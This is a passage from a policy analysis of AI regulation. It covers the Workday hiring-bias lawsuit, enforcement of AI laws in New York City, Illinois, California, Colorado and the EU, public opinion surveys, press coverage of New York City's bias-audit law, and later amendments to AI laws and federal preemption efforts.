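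The applicants have had more difficulty getting evidence. On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests secret because its lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice and Workday had not shared it with a regulator. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling makes published audits more valuable, because a company cannot keep figures secret once it has posted them online. It also gives companies a reason to do voluntary testing through their lawyers.

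On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the 15,000 people. It also said applicants reported similar results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison could weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it relies on accounts from people who joined the lawsuit. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both groups of employers. The applicants' expert could not analyse age because it was missing from the data they had obtained.

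The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The federal retreat and the states' response

Disparate-impact law is the main way older law can fill the gaps AI laws leave in hiring, because few people will find evidence that a vendor meant to discriminate. The federal government now opposes much of its enforcement, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give it low priority. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his case and cited its guidance on AI and adverse impact, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

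In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and accused the EEOC of violating civil rights laws. It said the agency's guidelines had in effect pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion (CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* (2026)).

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes this reasoning in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law prohibits only *unjustified* disparate impact. In 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows is defending her own agency's approach, but her example shows that an employer can often fix a disparity by dropping a bad test, without hiring anyone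 by race.

The president can stop agencies from bringing cases, but he cannot repeal the disparate-impact rule that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue. However, they lose the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before it goes to court. Mobley's difficulty in getting applicant data shows how much that power could matter. An individual may also struggle to hire a lawyer for a case worth only the lost pay from one job.

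In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that civil rights protections, including those against disparate impact, remain "legal, enforceable, and effective". The guidance creates no new rights and does not commit them to bringing any case. New York, California and Illinois signed it, but Colorado did not. New York's attorney general could therefore still treat a low ratio in a published audit as a reason to investigate an employer.

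Some states are also adapting older law to AI. California regulators have made clear that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Since 1 October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). A rejected applicant's chance of getting help from a public agency may now depend largely on where she lives.

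### What best tracks enforcement

The maximum penalty is a poor guide to how strongly a law is enforced. The EU can impose the largest fines in the table, but none have been widely reported, while claims of $1,000 each in Illinois have produced hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements. Those claims add up because thousands of people can join one lawsuit, and lawyers get paid for organising it.

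Who may enforce a law fits the enforcement record better than the gaps do, especially when combined with whether that person can see a breach. Workers in Illinois know that their employer scanned their fingers and whether they signed a form, while job applicants in New York City rarely know enough to spot a breach. Applicants can sue under federal discrimination law, but *Mobley* has taken almost four years, partly because companies hold so much of the evidence.

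This pattern comes from a small sample, and the two laws that let people sue are much older than the AI laws. After three years, Illinois's biometric law would have looked as neglected as New York City's audit law does now.

Substitution should make enforcement easier, since it replaces a difficult aim with something an official can check. That is roughly what happened in Illinois, where a court can look for a signed form. In New York City, looking for an audit on an employer's website is just as easy, but proving that a particular employer needed one is difficult. The gap in what the audit measures is therefore not the main obstacle to enforcement there.

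Wide gaps and weak enforcement may still appear together because the same negotiations can produce both. For example, legislators weakened SB 53's reporting duty and cut its maximum penalty in the same round of changes. A company that opposes a law has reasons to ask for both kinds of change.

The gap between a law's aim and its requirements can change separately from its enforcement. Suppose New York City let each rejected applicant claim $1,000 from an employer that used covered software without an audit. The gap would stay the same, because an employer could still publish an audit showing severe bias and keep using the software. But an employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could owe $5 million, about nine times the maximum fine for a year of daily violations, so lawyers would have a strong reason to look for unaudited tools. If the city instead required employers to fix biased software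 and left enforcement unchanged, the gap would shrink, but officials would be no better at finding violations.

A gap can affect enforcement directly when a law does not prohibit the harmful conduct. That may be why California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws instead of SB 53. If so, the gap affected his choice of law but did not stop him from suing.

### Few cases and good compliance

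A law may produce few cases because most companies obey it. The number of cases depends on four things:

*recorded cases* = companies covered × share in breach × share of breaches discovered × share of those pursued

The number of enforcement cases alone does not show whether almost all companies obey a law or most ignore it. Suppose a law covers 1,000 companies and officials pursue half of the breaches they discover. There will be 20 cases if 5% of the companies break the law and officials discover 80% of the breaches. There will also be 20 if 80% of the companies break it and officials discover only 5% of the breaches.

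The decline in Illinois lawsuits is ambiguous in the same way. Companies may have learned to get consent, or lawyers may have lost interest once the damages fell. Biometric Update also mentions that plaintiffs may have been running out of companies to sue. A survey of workplaces with fingerprint clocks could help. Compliance would be a good explanation if the share with signed consent forms rose as lawsuits fell, but the smaller damages would be a better one if that share stayed low.

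The most useful data for New York City would come from a random sample of employers, including those that have never published an audit. Inspectors would need to see how each employer used its software, decide whether the law applied, and then check for an audit and notices. The Comptroller's audit showed that the city had missed problems even at companies it inspected, so weak checking explains at least some of the low count.

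For SB 53, state officials could compare companies' confidential incident reports with the companies' internal logs and with incidents that journalists or outside researchers discover. A low number of reports would be reassuring if the logs also contained few reportable incidents. In the EU, authorities could test a random selection of products for banned functions and publish how many they tested and how many violations they found.

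## What the public expected and how it reacted

A gap between a law's aim and its requirements can disappoint only people who know about the law and expected it to work, and most people probably do not know about it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 and found that 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of one, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force a few months earlier. In the United States, fewer than 17% did.

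Job applicants have more reason than the general public to care about a law on hiring software, though they may not know such software has assessed them. Campaign groups and business associations follow AI bills closely and often try to change them.

### Surveys of the general public

Large majorities support AI rules in general. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 80% of respondents to the EU's 2026 Eurobarometer survey agreed that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if this placed some constraints on developers. Only 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. The EU postponed its high-risk rules that same year, but these answers do not show what people thought of the delay.

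Americans gave similar answers. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The advocacy group Public Citizen lists the result in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the answers cannot show support for any particular law.

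The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In Annenberg's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% answered "too little", including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

One poll covered measures closer to those in actual laws. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in June 2026, 89% of American adults wanted AI companies to disclose their safety-test results, and the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. It also found that 80% would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk. California's SB 53 partly meets the first of these wishes and does not meet the other two. Most people therefore want more than SB 53 provides, but this does not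 mean they expected more from it.

Trust in the government to regulate AI is low, though the figure depends on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But in Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, which asked about trust in "the U.S." to do this, 47% had little or no trust.

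Pew's first figure rose only slightly overall because opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans partly offset each other. The share lacking confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Between the two surveys, a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president, and Congress had not passed a general AI law. Many people were probably judging who was in charge rather than what any law required.

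Other polls show little sign of growing disappointment. In polls for Fox News, confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A three-point difference could be due to chance, though RealClearPolling describes it as increasing doubt.

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 revealed some of SB 53's limits but did not obviously change public opinion about the speed of AI development. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults gave a similar answer in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the later poll chose an answer.

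None of these questions was about a particular AI law, so none measured disappointment with one. Some people are clearly unhappy that there are too few rules. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a Utah teacher said the government would let AI companies "do whatever they want". She was complaining about a lack of regulation, not about a law that had failed to work as she expected.

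The Melbourne and KPMG survey shows how hard it is to interpret answers to general questions. Only 43% thought current safeguards were sufficient, and people who thought so were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67). The University of Melbourne and KPMG treat this as a reason to develop effective regulation. But the 43% figure was based on four statements, one of which was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with using AI. Someone who already trusts AI would probably agree with that statement, whatever the law requires.

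### Job applicants

There is even less evidence about the people New York City's audit law was meant to protect. The city had received no complaints by March 2024, eight months after enforcement began, and only two by June 2025. Reid Skibell, a lawyer who advises employers, told Ottaway that the absence of complaints suggested the law was "just not working" (*'Everyone Ignores' New York City's Workplace AI Law*, 2024).

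A low number of complaints could also mean that the law worked well or that applicants had never heard of it. Lack of awareness is the most likely explanation, since even trained students had trouble finding employers' audits and notices. The State Comptroller wrote in a newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often do not know when AI tools screen them. These applicants may be unhappy about being rejected but not blame the law.

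Those who had heard of the law may have expected too much from it. People of Color in Tech's *New NYC Law Requires Employers To Prove Their Hiring Algorithms Are Bias-Free* (July 2023) described the law as requiring employers to prove that their selections were free from sexism and racism. A Black applicant who believed this could reasonably assume that any software still in use had passed a test, and would then have had less reason to look up the figures.

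More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim against Workday under a 1967 federal law, objecting to how they believe a company's software treated them. That is a much stronger reaction than two complaints, but it does not show what they think of New York's audit.

National opinion about AI in hiring has not improved much either. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI gave worse hiring recommendations than people was almost the same as in 2023, although fewer than in 2023 thought AI was worse at driving, financial advice or medical advice. New Yorkers are only a small part of the sample, so the result does not measure the local law's effect.

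### Press descriptions of New York's law

Early reports often made the law sound stronger than it was. The Associated Press wrote in 2021 that audits would have to show that software did not discriminate. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* went further and said the city would fine companies for "undisclosed or biased AI use", although the law has no penalty for bias.

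The same impression was common when enforcement began in July 2023. An NBC News (2023) headline said companies would have to prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist, and the article said the software had to "pass" an audit. Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023) also said audits had to show the technology was free of racist or sexist bias.

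Yet both articles included the main criticisms. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told NBC News that the law had "lots of gaps", including its failure to cover age and disability. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, said several law firms were already advising clients that they did not have to comply. In the Axios article, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the audit consisted of a single statistical test, and an Axios journalist predicted the law "could easily be a flop". Someone who read only the NBC headline would have expected much more from the law than someone who read the whole article.

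By early 2024 the headlines had changed. Maurer's *New York City AI Law Is a Bust* (2024), written for the human-resources association SHRM, appeared in February. Ottaway's article followed two weeks later, with a headline that took the words "everyone ignores" from Skibell. Gerchick and colleagues, describing the change in coverage, noted another article that year which reported that the law had "largely failed".

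The immediate cause seems to have been the Cornell study, published that January, which found audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Ottaway wrote that the study had found most employers "opted out of complying", but the Cornell researchers had warned against treating missing audits as violations. The 2024 headline therefore went beyond the evidence, as the 2023 headline had in the opposite direction.

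Official descriptions have changed less. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still introduced the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. This description is accurate about the law's aim but leaves out what employers have to do.

### Campaigners and business groups

Civil-society groups judge New York's law mainly by whether it reduces discrimination. Twelve of them, including the NAACP and the AI Now Institute, signed a letter against the bill before it passed, according to Recruiting News Network's *New York City passed a flawed effort to regulate AI in recruiting*. After the law took effect, Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union disputed the claim that employers had to "prove" anything. They wrote that the audits did not examine whether the software measured the skills a job needed, and that some audits did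 not name the tool. They wanted broader audits that used realistic data and continued after a company started using the software.

Lawyers for employers also called the law a failure, but for different reasons. Several told Ottaway that publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer, and that the law gave no legal protection in return. Bradford Newman of the law firm Baker McKenzie said some clients had decided not to use AI hiring tools in the city. He considered this anti-competitive because some of the tools could be useful. A campaigner might count the same decision as a success if the abandoned software was biased.

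They also disagreed about what should replace it. Newman wanted a federal law, while Bradford Kelley of Littler Mendelson thought existing discrimination law was probably enough and called the New York law "useless". People who want stricter rules and people who want none can therefore both cite headlines that describe the law as a bust.

Business groups also object to the cost and uncertainty of new rules. In October 2026, the City Council was considering a larger package of AI bills that included private rights of action and rewards for whistleblowers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), that the package could impose significant burdens without matching benefits for consumers, and that the city should settle its standards before enforcing them. Stronger enforcement of the existing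 audit law would satisfy some of the law's civil-rights critics but make complaints like the Chamber's more likely. DLA Piper warned employers to expect a stricter approach after the Comptroller's critical audit.

Campaigners similarly wanted California's SB 53 to include compliance checks, while business groups wanted smaller fines. The number of dissatisfied groups would therefore be a poor measure of the gap between the law's aims and its requirements, because some groups want the law to achieve more and others want it to cost less.

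### Unmet promises in other fields

Research on privacy suggests that people can overestimate how much a law or policy protects them for years without noticing. In 2003, Joseph Turow, who studies media and marketing, found that 57% of American adults who used the internet at home wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. When Pew asked a similar question in 2014, 52% of internet users still thought a privacy policy ensured that a company kept their information confidential. The term "bias audit" could easily mislead applicants in the same way, because it sounds like a test that a product has to pass.

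People also rarely read the documents that would correct their assumptions. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and almost all the students missed the clause. Consent banners and privacy notices are at least shown to the people they concern, while New York's audits are often several clicks away on an employer's website.

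Robert Thomson and colleagues compared more than 20,000 election promises in 12 countries and found that parties that governed alone usually kept most of theirs. Voters still tend to think that politicians break their promises, a mismatch that the political scientist Elin Naurin has studied in Sweden. If people expect failure regardless of the record, low trust in government is weak evidence that a particular law has failed.

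Joe Soss and Sanford Schram studied how the 1996 reform of American welfare affected public opinion. Some Democrats had hoped the reform would make voters less hostile to welfare and to the party, but opinion barely changed. Soss and Schram argued that people learn from a policy directly when it affects their own lives, but depend on politicians and the media when it is distant from them. Most people have never looked at a bias audit or a frontier safety plan, so their opinion of these laws probably depends on what others tell them.

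None of these studies were about AI laws, which differ from welfare and privacy in many ways. But the findings are some evidence that the public wouldn't notice a gap between a law's stated aims and its actual requirements without help.

### Gap or publicity?

Publicity seems to explain the change in New York's headlines better than the gap between the law's aim and its requirements does. The city's final rule stayed the same from July 2023 to March 2024, so the audit fell equally far short of its aim throughout. By March 2024, however, researchers had counted the published audits and journalists had reported the number. The 2024 coverage was also mainly about employers who had posted nothing. If all 391 employers had published an audit, the headlines would probably have been much less critical, even if the software had been just as biased.

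The gap did matter to specialists. Civil-rights groups were already objecting to it in 2020, long before there were disappointing results to publicise. They were opposed rather than disappointed, since they had not expected the bill to work. Stoyanovich, by contrast, was cautiously hopeful. She supported the bill but told Vanian (2021) that "not much will change" if people passed the law and then did nothing more to strengthen it.

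No study seems to have separated the two causes for the general public. Researchers could tell all survey respondents that New York City requires bias audits, and tell only half of them that an employer may ignore a bad result. If that half trusted the city less, this would show that the gap can cause disappointment once people learn of it, but not how many people do.

Colorado's experience suggests that even specialists are not always happier with a law that comes closer to meeting its stated aims. The state's 2026 law promises less than its 2024 Act and comes closer to doing what it promises. Yet the privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), criticised the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements", including the duty of care, and complained that many industries were exempt. EPIC was judging the new law by the protection people might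 have had under the old one.

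## Which provisions are later cut, delayed or added

Legislators removed the duty of care from Colorado's AI law before the law took effect. On the *repair* account, amendments come later and strengthen the law, because people notice that a provision already in force falls short of its aim. On the less hopeful *early removal* account, the provisions closest to a law's stated aim cost companies the most, so companies fight them hardest and legislators drop them before they apply.

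### Research on older laws

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines why the US Congress amended some significant laws soon after passing them and left others alone. It looks mainly at conditions when a law passed, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified majorities. Later politics, court decisions and features of the law also mattered. The study's amendments included ones that strengthened a law and ones that weakened it, so the findings don't predict which of the two will happen.

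AI laws fit this pattern only partly. A broad coalition of governments and parties adopted the EU's AI Act and amended it two years later. Colorado's Act lasted no longer, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in 2024, which should have made it more durable. Governor Polis's letter of reservations suggests that the majority was less unified than it looked.

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were often cut, altered or eliminated, and the rate rose when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put the risk at 4 to 5% a year during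 a programme's first decade.

At that rate, 34 to 40% of programmes would change or end within ten years, but only 8 to 10% within two. AI laws have changed much faster. Legislators amended or replaced three of six prominent ones (New York City's, the EU's, Colorado's, California's SB 53, New York State's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law) within about two years of passing them. Six laws are too few for a reliable rate. Federal programmes also differ from regulations in that they usually give people money or a service, and those people complain when a programme ends.

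In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examined what happened after Congress enacted major reforms in areas including taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and emissions trading. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that these reforms were made on behalf of the general public and had no powerful groups behind them. Patashnik argues that such reforms last if they break up the old network of agencies, committees and interest groups and give new groups a reason to defend the change. Airline deregulation did both. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares, and new airlines built businesses that depended on competition. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but Congress remained free to grant new ones and did so.

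New York City's audit law has given a small group, the firms that sell bias audits, a reason to defend it. Colorado's 2024 Act never had time to create a similar group. Consultants had begun helping companies prepare, but no company had filed a yearly assessment, and no rejected applicant had used the Act to get an explanation.

Scheffler (2024) found a similar weakness in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-insurance law. Several major parts of the law were removed, some before they took effect, although political scientists generally expect social programmes to survive because their beneficiaries organise and people resist losses more strongly than they pursue gains. Congress repealed a planned public insurance scheme for long-term care after officials decided it was financially unsustainable. It postponed a tax on generous health plans twice, then repealed it in 2019 before anybody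 had paid it. By one estimate, repealing that tax and two others would cost the government about $375 billion over ten years.

Scheffler attributes these losses partly to *enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs*, in which concessions that help a law pass can make it easier to dismantle later. Colorado's long lead time may be an example. Polis signed the 2024 Act with almost two years to revise it before it took effect, which made signing easier and gave the Act's opponents time to organise.

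### The changes, sorted by provision

The table covers changes to the duties, rights, bans and dates in AI laws after legislatures passed them. An *outcome duty* requires a company to prevent a harm or achieve a result. *Documentation* covers records and assessments, mostly for the company or officials, and *disclosure* covers what a company must tell others.

| Type | Provision | Change | In effect when changed? |
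|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome duty | Colorado: reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Removed | No |
| Outcome duty | New York State: no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Removed | No |
| Outcome duty | EU: sufficient AI literacy among staff | Weakened | Yes |
| Documentation | Colorado: risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Removed | No |
| Documentation | EU: technical file for smaller companies, and registration of exempt systems | Shortened | No |
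| Documentation | Colorado: records for three years | Added | New |
| Disclosure | Colorado: public statements, notice of interaction with AI, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Removed | No |
| Disclosure | Colorado: notice before a decision | Weakened | No |
| Individual right | Colorado: explanation, correction and human review | Mostly weakened | No |
| Individual right | Colorado: divided liability in discrimination cases | Added | New |
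| Prohibition | EU: AI-made sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Added | New |
| Starting date | EU: high-risk duties, and marking by systems already on sale | Delayed | No |
| Starting date | Colorado: the whole law | Delayed twice | No |
| Starting date | New York City: enforcement of the audit law | Delayed | Law in effect, but not yet enforced |

Some of these labels are debatable. New York State's rule on unreasonable risk could count as a prohibition, but an official would have had to judge how much risk was acceptable, so it was closer to Colorado's duty of care than to a ban on a particular product. The table also leaves out changes to penalties and to which companies and products a law covers. For example, New York State cut its maximum fine, and the EU removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope.

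Eight rows in the table are cuts or weaker requirements, and in seven of them the provision had not yet taken effect. Because so much AI law has not taken effect, this would be unsurprising even if legislators were equally likely to change provisions before and after they started. A fairer comparison is the share of rules weakened or delayed in each group. Five main sets of rules either have taken effect and not been rewritten since, or were already in force when legislators amended them: New York City's audits, SB 53, and the EU's original bans, literacy duty and rules for general-purpose models. Legislators weakened only the literacy duty. Of five sets that had not taken effect, they cut or postponed four: Colorado's Act, New York State's RAISE Act, and the EU's high-risk and marking duties. The exception is Illinois's audit law, which the governor signed only in July 2026.

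Even this comparison probably overstates how much taking effect protects a provision, because the provisions that last until then may be the ones that fewer companies opposed.

### Early removal

Colorado and New York State both dropped their outcome duties before they applied, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's duty of reasonable care for frontier models. These duties would have let an official object to harm, or the risk of it, rather than to missing paperwork.

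When Colorado replaced its AI Act, it also removed paperwork such as impact assessments, which a company could write without changing its software. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the main change as a shift from internal governance to notice and consumer rights. The cuts therefore went beyond the provisions closest to the stated aim.

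A provision's cost to companies fits the pattern of additions and cuts better than its closeness to the law's aim does. The EU added bans that match their aim closely and cost most companies little, because few legitimate businesses need to make sexual images of people without consent. Colorado removed yearly assessments that were further from the aim of preventing discrimination and that thousands of employers, lenders and landlords might have had to pay for. But nobody seems to have measured the cost of each provision, and a scandal also contributed to the bans.

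Uncertainty may have mattered as much as expense. A duty of reasonable care is harder for a company to budget for than a yearly assessment until a court has interpreted that duty. The provisions that legislators removed in Colorado and New York State were among the vaguest in either law, so their early removal does not clearly show that companies objected to how ambitious they were.

### Repair

No row in the table shows legislators strengthening a provision because experience had shown it was too weak. The EU's new bans come closest, but legislators added them because the list of bans had a gap, not because an existing rule had failed in practice.

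A year after the State Comptroller's critical report, the New York City Council had ordered a study but had not rewritten the city's audit law, even though that law should have been the most likely to be fixed.

A year may be too short to expect a rewrite of the audit law. Congress took two decades to replace the Clean Air Act's failed system for listing hazardous pollutants. The Comptroller also mainly criticised the city's enforcement rather than the audit requirement, so officials could act on most of the recommendations without the Council. Employers have put little pressure on the Council to change the law in either direction. Companies that ignore it have so far paid no penalties, so they have no reason to campaign for repeal.

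Illinois legislators amended the state's biometric law in 2024, after many years of use, to limit the damages companies could owe. Employers knew how much they had paid in settlements, but a job applicant rejected by biased software usually does not know that it harmed her. As a law is used, its costs to companies therefore tend to become clear sooner than gaps in its protections.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

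Pressure from outside a legislature might explain the retreats better than either account. In the United States, most of that pressure has come from the federal government. In 2025 some members of Congress supported a moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI writes that it would have overridden all AI-specific state laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate rejected it that summer, but by November Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump wanted a single federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", a phrase Jung (2026) quotes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

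The executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 opens by citing American leadership in AI as the reason for acting (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. Colorado's was the only state AI law it named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

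An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to override state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to do so since December 2025 and argues that no agency can erase these laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

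xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case 15 days later, objecting that laws like Colorado's "promote ideological bias". The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. It is plausible but not certain that the order led the department to join. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement did not mention the new task force, and that the Commerce Department had still not released its list.

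In Congress, supporters of overriding state AI laws have gradually offered more regulation in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Under the draft, states could still regulate how AI is used but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). That division would probably spare laws on hiring decisions, like New York City's and Colorado's, and threaten laws on frontier developers, like SB 53.

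Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the override. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as a risk-based national framework. According to Capitol Releases, the revised version would require independent audits and incident reports, and its override was narrower after seven weeks of consultation.

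By September, senators were negotiating a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models, again paired with an override of state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the senators had published no bill text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

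### Whether outside pressure caused the cuts

Judging by the dates, federal pressure alone does not explain Colorado's retreat. Polis asked for changes when he signed the Act in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. Legislators first postponed it in August 2025, four months before the executive order. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado's reform bill was already due within days, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Proskauer thought the suit reflected a worry that efforts to amend the law might fail. Robert Rodriguez, the Act's main sponsor, explained the rewrite by telling CBS News that the first version had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time".

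Legislators failed to agree on a replacement in May and August 2025, then passed one in May 2026, soon after a federal court blocked enforcement. The lawsuit may explain why they succeeded this time, since they had also faced an approaching start date in August 2025 and had only delayed it.

In the repeal, legislators dropped the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked, which fits the federal objections particularly well. The exemption cost companies nothing, so cost does not explain its removal. But it was part of the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and legislators removed that whole definition along with the duty of care. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a new federal proposal in July that still singled out Colorado's Act, two months after its repeal.

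Federal pressure does not appear to have been the main cause of the retreats, since other states kept passing AI laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Illinois passed its law on frontier developers during this period. New York State weakened its RAISE Act in the month of the order, but the amendments also brought the act closer to the law California had passed three months earlier.

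The order cannot explain the EU's delay, which the Commission proposed three weeks before Trump signed the order. Concern about competitiveness is a better explanation for the EU, since it accounts for the relief on costly high-risk duties, though not for the new bans. Goodwin treats the EU's delay and Colorado's repeal as parts of a wider shift away from comprehensive AI laws. That may be right, but the EU's institutions reached their political agreement in the same month that Polis signed Colorado's replacement law, too late to have much influence on it.

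Industry lobbying is harder to separate from the early removal account. Companies lobby most against the provisions that would cost them most, so lobbying is one way high costs lead to amendments. Lobbying would be a separate explanation if companies had also defeated cheap provisions, or if expensive ones had survived wherever companies were badly organised. There have been too few changes so far to check this.

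### Laws that became stricter

According to Levy, state legislators backed away from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them. The legislators then returned with narrower bills on subjects such as children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. Following a single broad bill would therefore suggest that legislators are retreating, even though the number of laws is growing.

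The new requirements tend to address a specific harm or apply to only a few large companies. The EU's latest bans cover particular kinds of images. Illinois's yearly audits are demanding, but they apply only to large frontier developers, which can afford them and cannot easily claim otherwise.

Colorado's replacement is stricter than the old Act in some respects. It covers banks that the old Act exempted, and Goodwin thinks it may also cover software with less influence on a decision, because the software's output now only has to be more than a trivial factor. This second difference may be small, because the old Act already defined "substantial factor" broadly.

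Goodwin argues that companies may voluntarily adopt some of the measures Colorado cut. Because vendors and their customers can no longer shift liability for discrimination by contract, both have a reason to test their software and keep evidence that they took care. The incentive may be weak for companies that do not expect a discrimination claim.

Federal law may change next. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Senate Democrats are still debating how to move quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The research on federal programmes suggests that more changes will follow a switch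 in party control, but there is no general federal AI law to amend, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters, AsiaOne's source, that a crisis could build enough support. The EU added its bans on sexual images in roughly this way.
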